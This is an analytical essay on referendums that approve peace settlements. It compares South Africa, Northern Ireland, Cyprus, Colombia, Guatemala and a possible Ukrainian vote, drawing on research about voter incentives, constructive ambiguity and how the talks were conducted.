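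His main example is South Africa. In February 1992 President F. W. de Klerk's National Party lost a by-election in Potchefstroom, and his opponents said he had no authority to negotiate an end to white minority rule. A general election would have suited them, since the electoral system favoured rural areas where they were strong. De Klerk called a snap referendum for March instead. Only white people could vote, and they voted on whether they supported continuing his reforms, which aimed at a negotiated new constitution. The ballot did not set out the constitution's terms.

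De Klerk promised to resign and call elections if he lost. His party's officials expected 55% at best, but he won 68.7%. The African National Congress (ANC), the main movement against apartheid, objected to a racial ballot but informally backed a Yes vote. Its leader, Nelson Mandela, did not have to win a vote among his own supporters at the same time, and he assured white farmers that Zimbabwe's plans to nationalise farmland had no bearing on South Africa.

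The weakness of this arrangement is that voters consented before they knew the terms. De Klerk had said that he would treat a Yes as authority to sign binding agreements, and that he would ask white voters again only if the final settlement differed substantially from what his party envisaged. He would largely decide whether it did. Critics later accused him of breaking his promises on power-sharing, and the final settlement did not permanently guarantee it. In the 100-point example, bargainers who need no second vote can go back to dividing the points 50/50 and leave the voters with nothing.

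A mandate might also weaken the negotiator. Schelling's union officials gained leverage because their members could still reject the contract, and a leader who already has permission to sign can no longer point to that risk. Loizides instead expects that a leader who is certain to deliver can demand more in exchange. Both effects seem plausible, and the South African case doesn't show which is larger. De Klerk became more demanding after the vote, but the ANC no longer saw much reason to help him placate a weakened right wing.

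It is also hard to know how much the referendum contributed to the transition. Many white voters believed that a No would bring violence and sanctions, and Haider notes that the Yes campaign relied heavily on the message that there was no alternative. De Klerk later argued that fear of sanctions had little effect on his and his advisers' decisions, and the advisers said the same in interviews with Loizides, but this is weak evidence about the voters. The advisers also had some reason to judge the referendum favorably, since they had helped to plan it.

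A finished text gives voters something definite to judge, but Haider describes a "moral hazard" in which leaders see no need to consult the public during the talks because people will get their say in the referendum. By then, voters can no longer ask for changes.

Loizides argues that losing a mandate vote does less harm than losing a vote on a finished agreement, because the leader can resign without causing the text to fail. Leaders have sometimes ignored an unofficial defeat, as Ariel Sharon did in 2004 after members of his Likud party rejected his plan for Gaza. Opponents of peace can also use mandate votes, as Bosnian Serb leaders did in 1994 to refuse concessions.

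Iceland's vote of 29 August 2026 is a less encouraging example. The government asked about 265,000 eligible voters whether the country should resume talks on joining the European Union, which an earlier government had ended in 2015. It had moved the vote up from 2027 after Donald Trump repeatedly said "Iceland" by mistake in speeches about acquiring Greenland. The No side won by 52.8% to 47.2%, according to ABC News' *Icelandic voters reject a proposal to restart negotiations* (2026). Fishing was one of the opponents' main themes, although no one could say what fishing terms Iceland might have obtained, and the No vote means there will be no talks to find out. Icelanders also had little to fear from a No because they already had access to the EU's single market and passport-free travel area, whereas white South Africans expected their position to get worse. An early vote therefore probably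 works better for a leader whose public dislikes the status quo.

Ukraine has not settled when a referendum would be held or what it would ask. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in November 2026 that American negotiators had asked whether Ukraine would withdraw from the parts of the eastern Donbas region it still held in exchange for NATO membership. *Zelensky says U.S. raised territory-for-NATO trade-off* (Percival, 2026) quotes him as saying that he had no right to decide this alone and would ask Ukrainian society, but that no concrete proposal existed. The Jerusalem Post's *US asked if Ukraine would leave Donbas for NATO* adds that he would hold a referendum if Ukraine received a full package of security guarantees, a well-funded army and money for rebuilding. Ukrainians would then vote on a package that tied the most painful item to the most attractive ones. A vote held before Russia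 had agreed to terms would also serve partly as a mandate.

Most Ukrainians seem to want a say in any territorial concessions. h.ua's *72% українців хочуть референдум щодо можливих територіальних поступок* (2026) reports a Rating Group telephone poll of 1,000 people in late November, in which 72% wanted a referendum to decide on them, up from 68% in October, while 17% would leave the decision to the president and 7% to parliament. A campaign would probably have a lot to explain, since 28% knew nothing about the proposed security guarantees. In an opinion column, 24 Канал's *Референдум и выборы уже в 2027 году* (2026), the commentator Vadym Denysenko argues that such polls prepare the public for a referendum that the authorities want to hold on the same day as a presidential election, though he thinks any vote is still a long way off. A joint ballot would probably raise turnout but make it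 harder to separate people's opinion of the settlement from their opinion of Zelensky.

Under Ukraine's constitution, only a national referendum can change the country's territory, and the referendum law forbids holding one under martial law. Zelensky has ruled out recognising occupied land as Russian, so a troop withdrawal might not legally count as a change of territory, and the constitution might not require a vote on it. Either way, unless parliament changes the law, Ukraine would have to lift martial law before holding a referendum. That would probably require a ceasefire, and voters would then have to judge whether a No vote would end the ceasefire.

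## How Northern Ireland's settlement won approval and Cyprus's did not

Voters in Northern Ireland in 1998 and in Cyprus in 2004 also had to judge what would happen if they voted No. Each place had two communities with opposing national loyalties, and its voters had less than two months to consider a finished power-sharing plan. Northern Ireland approved its settlement, while Greek Cypriots rejected theirs by about three to one. In *Negotiations with Peace Settlement Referendums*, Amaral (2016) compares the two cases using interviews with negotiators, campaigners and journalists, and argues that the way negotiators conducted the talks strongly influenced the votes.

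### Elected negotiators and sufficient consensus

The conflict between Northern Ireland's unionists and nationalists began in the late 1960s and killed more than 3,500 people. Unionists, who were mostly Protestant, wanted to stay in the United Kingdom, while nationalists, who were mostly Catholic, wanted a united Ireland. Paramilitary groups on both sides did most of the killing. The best known was the Provisional IRA, which fought to end British rule.

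Voters chose the negotiators before the talks began. In May 1996, ten parties won seats in a new Forum, which entitled them to send delegates to the talks. The British government gave two extra seats to each of the ten largest parties so that two small parties linked to loyalist (pro-British) paramilitaries would get in. The Northern Ireland Women's Coalition, which Catholic and Protestant women had just founded to get women into the talks, got in under the same rule. The British and Irish governments also took part, and George Mitchell, a former US senator, chaired the talks.

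The negotiators took their main decisions by sufficient consensus. A proposal needed support from both governments and most of the parties, including parties that had together won majorities of both the unionist and the nationalist vote in 1996. This amounted to requiring concurrent majorities among the negotiators, and it allowed a party to walk out without ending the talks.

The governments had excluded Sinn Féin, the party associated with the IRA, until the IRA restored its ceasefire in 1997. When Sinn Féin joined the talks, Ian Paisley's Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) and the smaller UK Unionist Party left. Together they held 27 of the 61 unionist seats in the Forum. David Trimble's Ulster Unionist Party (UUP) held 30, one short of a unionist majority, so it needed the support of at least one of the small loyalist parties, which had two seats each. The moderate SDLP held 21 of the 38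 nationalist seats and could have provided a nationalist majority without Sinn Féin. The rule counted votes instead of seats, but the result was the same.

By early 1998 the parties had committed to almost nothing. They worked on the principle that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed, which made concessions safe to discuss but also easy to put off. Mitchell proposed a deadline of 9 April. He wanted a referendum in late May and a new Assembly in place before the July parades, which often brought violence.

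In the final week, the two governments insisted that their draft on cross-border institutions go to the parties unchanged, although Mitchell believed Trimble could not accept it. Trimble rejected it because unionists feared the new bodies would be a first step towards a united Ireland. The prime ministers, Tony Blair and Bertie Ahern, came to Belfast to help renegotiate it, and the parties reached agreement on Good Friday, 10 April.

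### What the agreement left open

The agreement created an Assembly and a government in which unionists and nationalists would share power, and a council of ministers from both parts of Ireland. Northern Ireland would stay in the United Kingdom unless a majority of its people voted to leave, and the Republic would drop its constitutional claim to the territory. Unionist leaders could therefore say that the union was safe, and nationalist leaders could say that there was now a peaceful route to Irish unity. Both claims were true, and they would not conflict unless a majority came to favour unity.

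Disarming the paramilitaries, known as decommissioning, was a more urgent problem. The UUP wanted to make it a condition of taking part in the new institutions, but Sinn Féin would not accept this. In the final text, the parties promised to use any influence they had to achieve disarmament within two years of the referendums, but the text did not make disarmament a precondition for Sinn Féin to join the government. During the campaign, the UUP told its voters that disarmament would come first, while Sinn Féin told its voters that it would not.

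Constructive ambiguity is wording that each side can read in its own way and therefore accept. In a hypothetical electorate of 100, 30 unionists will vote Yes only if weapons must be given up before Sinn Féin takes office, and 43 nationalists will vote Yes only if there is no such condition. The other 27 will vote No whatever the text says. A text that clearly includes the condition gets 30 votes, and one that clearly excludes it gets 43. An ambiguous text gets 73 and passes. But when Sinn Féin eventually takes office, with or without prior disarmament, either the unionists or the nationalists who voted Yes will find that they did not get what they voted for.

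Negotiators can also defer a question openly, as they did with policing. Unionists and nationalists disagreed deeply about reform of the mainly Protestant police force, and the agreement left the matter to an independent commission. Voters didn't know what the commission would recommend, but they could see that the question was still open.

### The campaign and the result

The British government sent the text to every household. Quintin Oliver, who directed an independent Yes campaign run by community groups, told Amaral that the 20,000-word document left people confused and suspicious, and that they looked to politicians, church leaders and other public figures to explain it. Survey research that Amaral cites found that No voters knew less about the agreement than Yes voters. That doesn't show that knowledge produced support, since people who liked the agreement may have been more willing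 to read about it.

Oliver had hoped to unite all the parties that supported the agreement in one campaign, but only the Women's Coalition joined. The others were about to compete for seats in the new Assembly, and the UUP was too divided to join. Some of its negotiators had walked out hours before the deal, believing that Blair had pressed Trimble into conceding too much. The DUP and the UK Unionists campaigned for a No vote.

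Support in polls was above 80% just after the agreement but then fell to between 50% and 60%, largely because unionists were turning against it. UUP politicians had begun to criticise the terms in public, and the early release of paramilitary prisoners was especially unpopular. Twelve days before the vote, Sinn Féin gave IRA prisoners a triumphant welcome at a party convention, which reassured republicans who doubted the agreement but alarmed unionists. Trimble and the SDLP's leader, John Hume, later shook hands on stage at a U2 concert to show that the agreement had support on both sides.

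On 22 May, 81% of Northern Ireland's electorate voted. *The 1998 Referendum on The Agreement*, from CAIN, a university archive on the conflict, lists 676,966 votes for Yes (71.1%) and 274,879 for No. The Republic voted on the same day, and ratification needed a majority in both places, according to *A resounding vote for Irish peace* (Cullen and Neuffer, 1998). Northern voters were asked whether they supported the agreement, and southern voters whether they approved the related change to the Irish constitution (Peace Accords Matrix, *Right of Self-Determination*). In the Republic, 94.4% voted Yes on a turnout of about 56%.

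People throughout Ireland had not voted together on the same issue since 1918, according to The Irish News' *The Good Friday Agreement referendum 20 years on* (2018). This mattered to nationalists because they could present the two referendums as a single decision by the whole island. An SDLP negotiator told Amaral that this made the second vote very important to his party.

Officials in Northern Ireland counted all the ballots together, so any figure for one community is an estimate. Amaral uses estimates from Melaugh and McKenna's *Results of the Referenda in Northern Ireland and Republic of Ireland*, which put the Yes vote at 96–97% among nationalists and 51–53% among unionists. If those estimates are right, unionists cast roughly 57% of the votes, and their majority for the agreement would have disappeared if about 11,000 of them, little more than 1% of everyone who voted, had switched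 from Yes to No.

Another estimate, from Participedia's *The Belfast Agreement Northern Ireland Referendum 1998* (2021), is that 99% of Catholics and 57% of Protestants voted Yes. Surveys can overstate support for the winning side because some people who voted the other way may not admit it. The *Northern Ireland Referendum and Election Survey, 1998* took place after the Assembly election in June, when everyone knew the referendum result. Unionists probably voted Yes by only a small majority.

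### The cost of two readings

After the referendum, Trimble refused to form a government until the IRA disarmed, and the IRA refused to disarm. Ministers did not take office until December 1999. The government worked badly until Britain suspended it in October 2002. The IRA did not finish disarming until 2005, five years after the agreement's target date.

Unionist voters moved away from the UUP, which had told them disarmament would come first. In 2003 the DUP, which had opposed the agreement, overtook the UUP to become the largest party in the Assembly. Power-sharing returned in 2007 after further negotiations at St Andrews, this time under the DUP and Sinn Féin. It collapsed again in 2017, though the immediate disputes were no longer about disarmament.

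The ambiguity was probably still justified despite the damage it did. Neither the UUP nor Sinn Féin would have signed the other's version, so a clearer text might never have reached the voters. Participedia counts 55 deaths from the conflict in 1998 and 8 in 1999. The damage came partly from timing, because the parties had to settle the question of weapons before they could form their first government. The wording on Irish unity, by contrast, has lasted because no majority for unity has yet forced anyone to act on it.

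### The Annan Plan

Cyprus has been divided since 1974, when Turkey invaded after a coup backed by the military government in Greece. Greek Cypriots run the internationally recognised republic in the south, and only Turkey recognises the Turkish Cypriot state in the north. From 1999 the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, and his envoy, Álvaro de Soto, tried to reunite the island in time for it to join the European Union. Their plan proposed a federation of two states with a rotating presidency, a gradual reduction in foreign troops and the transfer of some land to the Greek Cypriot side.

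The Cyprus referendum was partly a way to proceed without the signature of Rauf Denktash, the veteran Turkish Cypriot leader. A member of the Greek Cypriot delegation told Amaral that this was the aim, though Annan said that reunification should be an act of the people on each side and not of their leaders. The leaders would only have to agree to hold a vote. Denktash refused even that in March 2003, and the talks stopped for almost a year.

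When talks resumed in February 2004, the two sides agreed that Annan would decide anything they had not settled by the end of March. This ensured a finished text but removed much of the reason to compromise. Mehmet Ali Talat, who led the Turkish Cypriots in the last round, told Amaral that his side was trying to persuade the UN, not negotiating with the Greek Cypriots, and that he would have had to give up more in direct talks. The Greek Cypriot president, Tassos Papadopoulos, refused to meet Talat's delegation face to face. Annan filled the gaps and presented the plan on 31 March, less than four weeks before the vote.

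Neither community's leader had to defend the plan. Papadopoulos made a tearful televised appeal for a resounding No, saying the plan met Turkey's demands and ignored Greek Cypriot concerns. Denktash also campaigned against it. Approval required a majority in each community. On 24 April, 65% of Turkish Cypriots voted Yes but only 24% of Greek Cypriots did, so the plan failed.

The counting rule probably did not decide either case. About two-thirds of all Cypriot voters rejected the Annan Plan, so it would also have lost under a single island-wide majority. If the estimates of unionist support are right, the Good Friday Agreement would have narrowly passed even if separate majorities had been required.

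The Annan Plan also shows that detail doesn't protect a text from suspicion. Its main document ran to more than 190 pages, with another 250 of annexes, while the Good Friday Agreement was about 40 pages long. Annan said the plan left nothing to negotiate later. Papadopoulos still told voters that it contained dangerous obscurities about security, and few of them could have checked.

### What a No would have cost

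Greek Cypriots could vote No without losing EU membership. American and UN diplomats had hoped to use membership as a reward for a settlement, but in December 2002 EU leaders accepted Cyprus without one, after Greece threatened to block the entry of all ten new members. The republic was due to join on 1 May 2004, a week after the referendum. Papadopoulos argued that the plan would weaken the republic just as membership was about to strengthen it. Anyone who believed him had a reason to expect a better offer later, which raised the voters' reversion point. No such offer had come by the time Amaral finished her study twelve years later.

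Turkish Cypriots had much more to lose if the plan failed. They would remain isolated and dependent on Turkey instead of joining the EU with the rest of the island. But many feared that Greek Cypriots would dominate a reunited state.

The losses from a No vote were less clear in Northern Ireland. Nationalists would have lost a guaranteed share of power and the new links with Dublin. Unionists would have remained in the United Kingdom, but under direct rule from London and perhaps with a return to violence. Most of Amaral's interviewees thought that voters had said Yes because they were tired of the conflict, not necessarily because they liked the terms.

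These incentives alone predict the order of the results fairly well. Nationalists and Turkish Cypriots had the most to gain from a Yes and gave it the most support. Unionists had mixed incentives and divided almost evenly. Greek Cypriots had the least to fear from a No and gave the least support to a Yes.

### Did the conduct of the talks matter?

Amaral argues that open and inclusive talks help a settlement win approval at the polls. A party that helped write the text has a stake in defending it. Community groups that have followed the talks can quickly form a Yes campaign. Voters who have already heard the main compromises discussed are harder to frighten in the last few weeks before the vote.

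Amaral's best evidence comes from comparing the two communities in Cyprus, which had the same mediator, text and voting date. The secrecy of the talks and Annan's power to complete the text, which many researchers had blamed for the plan's defeat, also applied to Turkish Cypriots, who voted Yes. She found that the talks had in practice been more open in the north. Trade unions, business groups and opposition parties had been organising there since 2000 to press Denktash to negotiate. De Soto met some of their leaders informally, and journalists and academics went through successive drafts on the radio. By the referendum, the Yes campaign had effectively been running for more than a year.

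Greek Cypriots had no comparable debate. Several of Amaral's interviewees said politicians had never properly explained that the UN was negotiating a federation. Voters could not check Papadopoulos's claim that Annan had favoured Turkey when he completed the plan, because Annan published his detailed account only after the vote. The state-funded television channel did not let De Soto appear, so he could not answer the claim there.

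She also ranks the four communities by how fully their parties took part in the talks, with nationalists first, followed by Turkish Cypriots, unionists and Greek Cypriots. Their Yes votes fall in the same order, which fits her argument. But the incentives predict that order too, so the ranking can't separate the two explanations.

Incentives may also partly explain who was included. Amaral accepts that the prospect of EU membership helped start the movement in northern Cyprus. If Turkish Cypriots organised because they badly wanted a settlement, many would probably have voted for one even if de Soto had never met their leaders. Amaral also suggests that leaving the talks in Northern Ireland removed any incentive for the DUP to support the agreement. But the DUP left because it would not negotiate with Sinn Féin, and it would probably have opposed any agreement that Sinn Féin could sign.

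Taking part in the talks also did not guarantee support. Papadopoulos led his side's delegation and then campaigned against the plan, and UUP negotiators opposed the agreement that their own leader had accepted. Amaral attributes these cases to Annan's power to complete the text and to British pressure on Trimble, both of which left politicians less responsible for the outcome. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because the theory can then fit the evidence whether negotiators support a deal or oppose it.

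The campaigns also mattered. Support in Northern Ireland shifted by at least 20 percentage points in the six weeks after the talks ended, with no change to the text. In Cyprus, the main Greek Cypriot party to back a Yes had already seen polls putting the No vote above 60% when it decided to do so, so the campaign may have enlarged an existing majority. Later surveys found that Greek Cypriots objected most to the plan's security provisions, especially those on Turkish troops. Amaral points out that Papadopoulos had spent the campaign telling them to worry about these provisions.

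Amaral chose the two cases because their results differed, and she interviewed people in 2014, a decade or more after those results. A negotiator whose settlement passed may remember the talks as more open than they seemed at the time. Amaral accepts that her method can't show that the conduct of the talks was enough to produce either result.

The larger difficulty is that the possible causes occurred together. Northern Ireland had inclusive talks, a largely sympathetic press and a frightening alternative, while Greek Cypriots had closed talks, a mostly hostile press and EU membership a week away. To separate these causes, researchers would need a case in which the talks were open but a No vote had mild consequences, or the talks were closed but a No vote had serious ones. Turkish Cypriots, who voted Yes, come closest to the second case, but their informal contacts with the mediators meant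 their talks were not fully closed.

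## How Colombia's rejected settlement was renegotiated

Colombian voters rejected their government's peace accord with the FARC guerrillas on 2 October 2016, and the negotiators finished a revised accord 41 days later. Unlike Greek Cypriots after 2004, Colombians got a revised settlement, but it was not put to a popular vote.

The FARC, a left-wing guerrilla army, had been fighting the state since 1964. In *Out of the darkness?*, Valenzuela estimates that the conflict killed around 220,000 people and drove more than 6 million from their homes.

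### Talks without the opposition

Álvaro Uribe, president from 2002 to 2010, badly weakened the FARC guerrillas without defeating them. Juan Manuel Santos, his former defence minister, succeeded him with Uribe's backing, winning 69% of the vote, and then secretly contacted the FARC. When Santos announced formal talks in 2012, Uribe broke with him and later founded a party, Centro Democrático, to oppose him.

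Only the government and the FARC negotiated, first in Oslo and then in Havana. Santos proposed a popular vote in January 2013, although no law obliged him to hold one (Matanock and García-Sánchez, 2017, *The Colombian Paradox*). The FARC preferred a constituent assembly, like the one that had rewritten the constitution in 1991, and paused the talks that August to study his bill for the vote. Uribe suggested that the vote was an electoral ploy, since Santos first planned to hold it alongside the next elections. Santos called his opponents "enemies of peace" and said that voters would have their say. Matanock and García-Sánchez think he hoped a popular majority would override an opposition he could not win over.

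President Juan Manuel Santos had some reason to expect a majority in the plebiscite. In the 2014 presidential election, which was largely about the talks, he beat Álvaro Uribe's candidate, Óscar Iván Zuluaga, with about 51% in the second round. That was the closest he had come to a popular mandate for the talks, but his support later fell. By October 2016 his approval rating was 29% and Uribe's was 52%, according to *Opposition Support and the Experience of Violence Explain Colombian Peace Referendum Results* (Dávalos, Morales and colleagues, 2018).

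Colombian law normally required more than half the electorate to take part in a plebiscite. For this one, Congress dropped the turnout rule and required only that Yes win more votes than No and that at least 13% of registered voters, about 4.5 million of 34.9 million, vote Yes. Opponents therefore had nothing to gain from a boycott.

### The vote of 2 October

The government and the FARC signed the accord in Cartagena on 26 September 2016. Bell (2016) notes in *Lex Pacificatoria Colombiana* that, at 297 pages, it was the longest agreement that any government and armed group had produced to end an internal conflict. Voters had one question to answer, and its wording strongly favored the Yes side: did they support the final agreement to end the conflict and build a stable and lasting peace?

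Three polls before the vote put Yes at 55%, 62% and 66%, but No won by 50.2% to 49.8%, a margin of slightly more than 53,000 votes out of about 13 million. 62.6% of registered voters did not vote, the highest rate in 22 years (Álvarez-Vanegas, Garzón-Vergara and Bernal 2016, *Voting for Peace*). Yes received 6.4 million votes, well above the 13% threshold, so the accord failed only because No received more. Under the usual turnout rule, the plebiscite would have been invalid whichever side was ahead.

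The vote was so close that many things could have decided it. Hurricane Matthew kept people at home on the Caribbean coast, where Santos was strong. His coalition's local politicians also did little to get their supporters to the polls. Álvarez-Vanegas and colleagues calculate that in the coastal department of Atlántico alone, Yes would have gained 271,000 votes, five times the national margin, if these politicians had worked as hard as they did in 2014.

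The storm and the idle politicians may explain why No finished slightly ahead, but they explain less well why the vote was so close when the accord had led comfortably in the polls. Dávalos and colleagues note that earlier research on referendums had given reason for pessimism, because undecided voters tend to fall back on the status quo and campaigners find a complicated proposal easier to attack than to defend.

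### Why people voted No

Voting in the 2016 plebiscite closely resembled voting in the 2014 election. Restrepo Gómez and Ochoa Bilbao (2025), in *Caracterización de la participación ciudadana en consultas populares*, find a correlation of 0.82 across Colombia's departments between Santos's share in 2014 and the Yes share in 2016 (1 would be a perfect match). Dávalos and colleagues modelled the result in 860 municipalities, accounting for violence, unemployment, economic growth and inflation, and found that support for Centro Democrático in 2014 was the strongest predictor of a low Yes vote.

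People may have voted No because Uribe told them to, or they may have supported his party in 2014 because they already disliked the talks. The 2014 election results cannot distinguish between these explanations, because Uribe and Santos had taken opposite sides on the talks before both votes.

Matanock and García-Sánchez use timing to try to separate the effect of the agreement's terms from the effect of politicians' cues. They draw on twelve national surveys from 2004 to 2016, each with about 1,500 face-to-face interviews. Well over 60% of Colombians favoured a negotiated solution before Santos and Uribe fell out in early 2011, and 55–58% afterwards, until support recovered in 2016. The drop began before the negotiators announced their first agreed point in May 2013, so the terms cannot have caused it. They tentatively conclude that voters were taking cues from politicians, as people often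 do on complicated subjects far from their daily lives.

They also find that Uribe's supporters turned against a negotiated peace more sharply than other people did, but they changed how they identified his supporters, which weakens the comparison. For the 2011 survey they counted people who had voted in 2010 for Santos, whom Uribe had backed. For 2014 and 2016 they counted people who intended to vote for Zuluaga. People who disliked the talks had good reason to prefer Zuluaga, so the gap may have widened partly because opponents of the talks joined Uribe's camp, rather than because his existing supporters changed their minds.

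The surveys are stronger evidence of which parts of the accord people disliked. In 2016, most people in both camps supported a negotiated settlement, but few wanted to accept the political concessions it required.

| | Uribe's camp | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Create conditions for the FARC to take part in politics | 13% | 35% |
| Let the FARC form a political party | 11% | 23% |

Land reform, by contrast, had about 80% support. Uribe seldom attacked it and instead directed his criticism at the FARC's role in politics and the lenient punishment for its crimes.

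An experiment by Matanock and Natalia Garbiras-Díaz, also reported in *The Colombian Paradox*, shows that the FARC's endorsement could make a proposal look like a concession. They asked people in the areas worst affected by the war about a plan to give those areas more political representation. Support was 44.4% when they only described the plan, but 31% when they added that the FARC had endorsed it, even though everyone in the sample lived in a region that would gain seats.

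The experiment is better evidence of cause than the surveys because the only difference was the mention of the FARC. But it concerned one proposal, in regions unusually favourable to the accord, and it did not measure how anyone voted. It also points to a problem that no drafting could have solved, because the FARC had to endorse every clause of an agreement it was going to sign.

Experience of the war mattered too, but its effect depended on who had carried out the attacks. *Who Shot the Bullets?* (Kreiman and Masullo, 2020) compares municipal results with records of attacks between 1988 and 2010. The total number of attacks made no difference to the vote. Support for the accord was higher where the FARC had been more violent, and lower where right-wing paramilitaries and their successors had been more violent.

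Kreiman and Masullo argue that people voted for whatever seemed likely to keep them safe. The accord would stop the FARC from attacking, but it did not cover the paramilitaries' successors, who opposed it and might punish a town that voted Yes. In Bojayá, where the FARC had committed one of its worst massacres, 96% voted Yes, compared with only 30% in Ocaña, a paramilitary stronghold. A community leader in Ocaña told the researchers that armed groups had influenced the vote through threats and extortion.

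The average effects were much smaller than those two towns suggest. The article describes its estimates as the effect of a 1% rise in attacks, but they apply to a much larger rise because the model uses the logarithm of attacks. In the model, a municipality with ten times as many FARC attacks as another has an expected Yes vote about 2.4 percentage points higher, while a ten-point better result for Santos in 2014 is associated with a Yes vote almost six points higher.

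Municipal averages can also mislead, because the people who suffered most in a town may not be those who voted Yes. Political Violence at a Glance's *War Dynamics and the "NO" Vote in the Colombian Referendum* shows that results often differed between polling stations in the same small municipality.

This research suggests that party loyalty shaped the vote more than any other factor researchers have measured, and that impunity and political rights for the FARC were the accord's most vulnerable provisions. It doesn't show which change to the text, if any, would have persuaded a No voter to vote Yes.

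Researchers also disagree about whether broader talks would have helped. Katy Collin, writing for Good Authority the week of the vote, argued that the negotiators had been too removed from Colombian society, much as Amaral argued about Cyprus. But Dávalos and colleagues point out that the talks were fairly open by the usual standards. The United Nations and a Colombian university organised five national forums to gather proposals, and victims, indigenous leaders and retired officers all contributed. During the campaign, citizens registered 1,676 committees for the accord and 166 against it. The important group missing from the talks was probably Uribe's party, which represented nearly half of the voters in the last election, but it is far from clear that he would have accepted a seat.

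### Forty-one days

Before the plebiscite, Santos and his negotiators said there was no Plan B. Many voters evidently did not believe them. These voters said afterwards that they had wanted a renegotiation, and one followed. Santos called his negotiators immediately after the result, and both sides announced that their ceasefire would continue.

The government then held more than 60 meetings and collected about 500 proposals, according to El Palpitar (2016), a Colombian news site. Santos met Uribe in person to discuss peace. Cancillería de Colombia's *Notas sobre los cambios, ajustes y precisiones del nuevo Acuerdo Final* (2016) explains that officials also consulted groups that had supported the accord, including victims, churches and businesses. The negotiators returned to Havana on 5 November with instructions to keep negotiating until they had a deal, and they announced one a week later.

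They met several of the No side's demands, at least in part:

- The FARC would have to declare all its assets and hand them over, as CounterVortex's *Colombia* reports.
- Higher courts would hear cases of drug trafficking under the ordinary penal code (Daily Sabah's *FARC, Colombian gov't strike new peace deal* (2016)).
- Investigators would have two years to open cases, a narrower window than before (ASIL's *Colombian Government Reaches New Peace Agreement with Rebels* (2016)).
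- The whole accord would no longer become part of the constitution, a change that Resumen (2016) lists among the most important.
- Clearer wording would reassure people who feared that the first text threatened private property or the traditional family.

The No side had less success with its two most prominent demands. FARC leaders could still run for high office, as El Palpitar noted the day after the announcement. Those who confessed to war crimes would still avoid prison, although the new text gave more detail on where and how their liberty would be restricted.

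The FARC had agreed to changes in 56 of the 57 areas into which the government had sorted the No leaders' proposals. Anyone could cite this total as evidence that the government had listened, but it counts a clarification about property the same as a refusal to bar war criminals from Congress. The government could therefore honestly say that it had accepted most of the proposals, even though it had rejected the ones Uribe cared about most.

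The renegotiation also offers some support for Schelling's idea that a difficult constituency can strengthen a negotiator. The government's peace commissioner, Sergio Jaramillo, said the FARC had accepted terms that are not easy for a guerrilla force, including cuts to concessions it had already won (Diario La Región (2016)). Before the October vote, the government could only warn that voters might reject generous terms, but now it could show that they had. The FARC still refused to give way on prison and political office, presumably because commanders who expect prison and a lifetime ban from politics have little reason to disarm. There may have been no text on those two points that both the FARC and Uribe would have accepted.

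### A better deal or a way round the voters

Hours before the announcement, Uribe asked that the new text not be final until opponents and victims had reviewed it. The government declared it final anyway. Its chief negotiator, Humberto de la Calle, said nobody had promised the No leaders a chance to review it. The No leaders replied that the Colombian people had to approve the whole accord or at least the disputed points, as El Palpitar reported.

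Santos and the FARC's leader, Rodrigo Londoño, signed the 310-page accord in Bogotá on 24 November. The Los Angeles Times' *Colombia government, rebels sign revised peace agreement* (2016) called the ceremony far more modest and sombre than the one in September. Santos then sent the accord to Congress. The Senate approved it 75 to 0 on 29 November, and the House approved it 130 to 0 the next day. Centro Democrático, which held about a fifth of the Senate and a ninth of the House, walked out of both votes.

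In a statement from Colombia's foreign ministry, De la Calle accepted that support for the new text would not be unanimous but argued that democratic debate had given it a broader base than the old one. The opposition accused the government of betraying the people's will. In early 2017, the International Crisis Group wrote that the opposition was angry about the few key proposals that negotiators had left out and about its exclusion from the final review.

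The government had practical reasons to hurry. FARC fighters were waiting in temporary camps under a fragile ceasefire, and a clash on 13 November had already killed two of them. Another plebiscite would have meant months of uncertainty and might have failed too, leaving the FARC with little reason to keep negotiating.

The voters' rejection of the accord also threatened the fast procedure that Congress had created for passing the laws the accord required. As Bell explains, Congress had made that procedure conditional on popular endorsement. In December the Constitutional Court ruled that endorsement could be a longer process, which Congress could complete after the public had taken part. The ruling saved the fast procedure, but it also gave opponents another reason to say that the government had changed the rules after losing.

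The first text would have passed in October if about 27,000 people, or one No voter in 240, had switched to Yes. The revised text, which gave the No side much of what it had asked for, could plausibly have won over that many, provided it did not lose as many Yes voters or discourage them from turning out.

The research on elite cues makes this less certain. Better terms should have won over some No voters if they had mainly objected to the terms, but not if they were mainly following Uribe, who remained opposed. A second plebiscite would have helped show which explanation was right. Without one, the claim of a broader base rested largely on the votes of parties that had also supported the first text.

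The opposition's strongest argument is that Santos had told Colombians they would decide, but did not let them vote on the revised agreement after they rejected the first. He was not legally obliged to hold the first vote, so he had no obvious obligation to hold a second. The No campaign had also asked for a renegotiation and got one, with real concessions. It had never won a majority for its own demands, and its 0.4-point victory did not entitle its leaders to write the next agreement themselves.

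Matanock and García-Sánchez conclude more broadly that popular votes can deepen divisions among politicians and that governments should instead satisfy enough of the important factions directly. Colombia's experience only partly supports this. The vote clearly failed to reconcile Santos and Uribe, but they had fallen out years earlier, and no one can know how Uribe would have behaved if Santos had gone straight to Congress in September. Matanock and García-Sánchez also suggest that if a referendum is necessary, it could be limited to the areas most affected by war. Those areas mostly voted Yes, so the accord might well have passed, but voters elsewhere would have had no say, even though they too would have had to live with FARC politicians in the national Congress.

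### Guatemala in 1999

Guatemala's government and its guerrillas signed a final peace accord in December 1996, after 36 years of war. Unlike Colombia's accord, some of its promises legally needed a popular vote because they required changes to the constitution. On 16 May 1999, Guatemalans voted on 50 reforms grouped into four questions, covering indigenous and social rights, the legislature, the executive and the courts. None of the four won half of the ballots, and more than 81% of registered voters did not vote.

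Restrepo Gómez and Ochoa Bilbao find that party loyalty mattered much less in Guatemala than in Colombia. Several presidents had taken part in the Guatemalan talks, so the peace was not tied to one politician, and the Yes vote was almost unrelated to the previous presidential result. Evangelical churches opposed the recognition of indigenous ceremonial sites and beliefs. Abstention was lower in areas with more indigenous people, who had the most to gain, and higher in areas with more murders.

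No quick renegotiation followed, likely in part because the guerrillas had disarmed two years earlier, so the rejection did not threaten to restart the war. Colombia, by contrast, held its plebiscite before the FARC gave up its weapons. This timing made a No vote more dangerous, but it also gave the government an urgent reason to negotiate a second agreement.

### The accord after ten years

More than 13,600 FARC members handed over their weapons, and the group became a legal political party. In 2017, Colombia had its lowest murder rate in over three decades. *A diez años del Acuerdo de Paz* (Navarro, 2026) reports that about 85% of the more than 14,300 accredited former combatants still live within the law.

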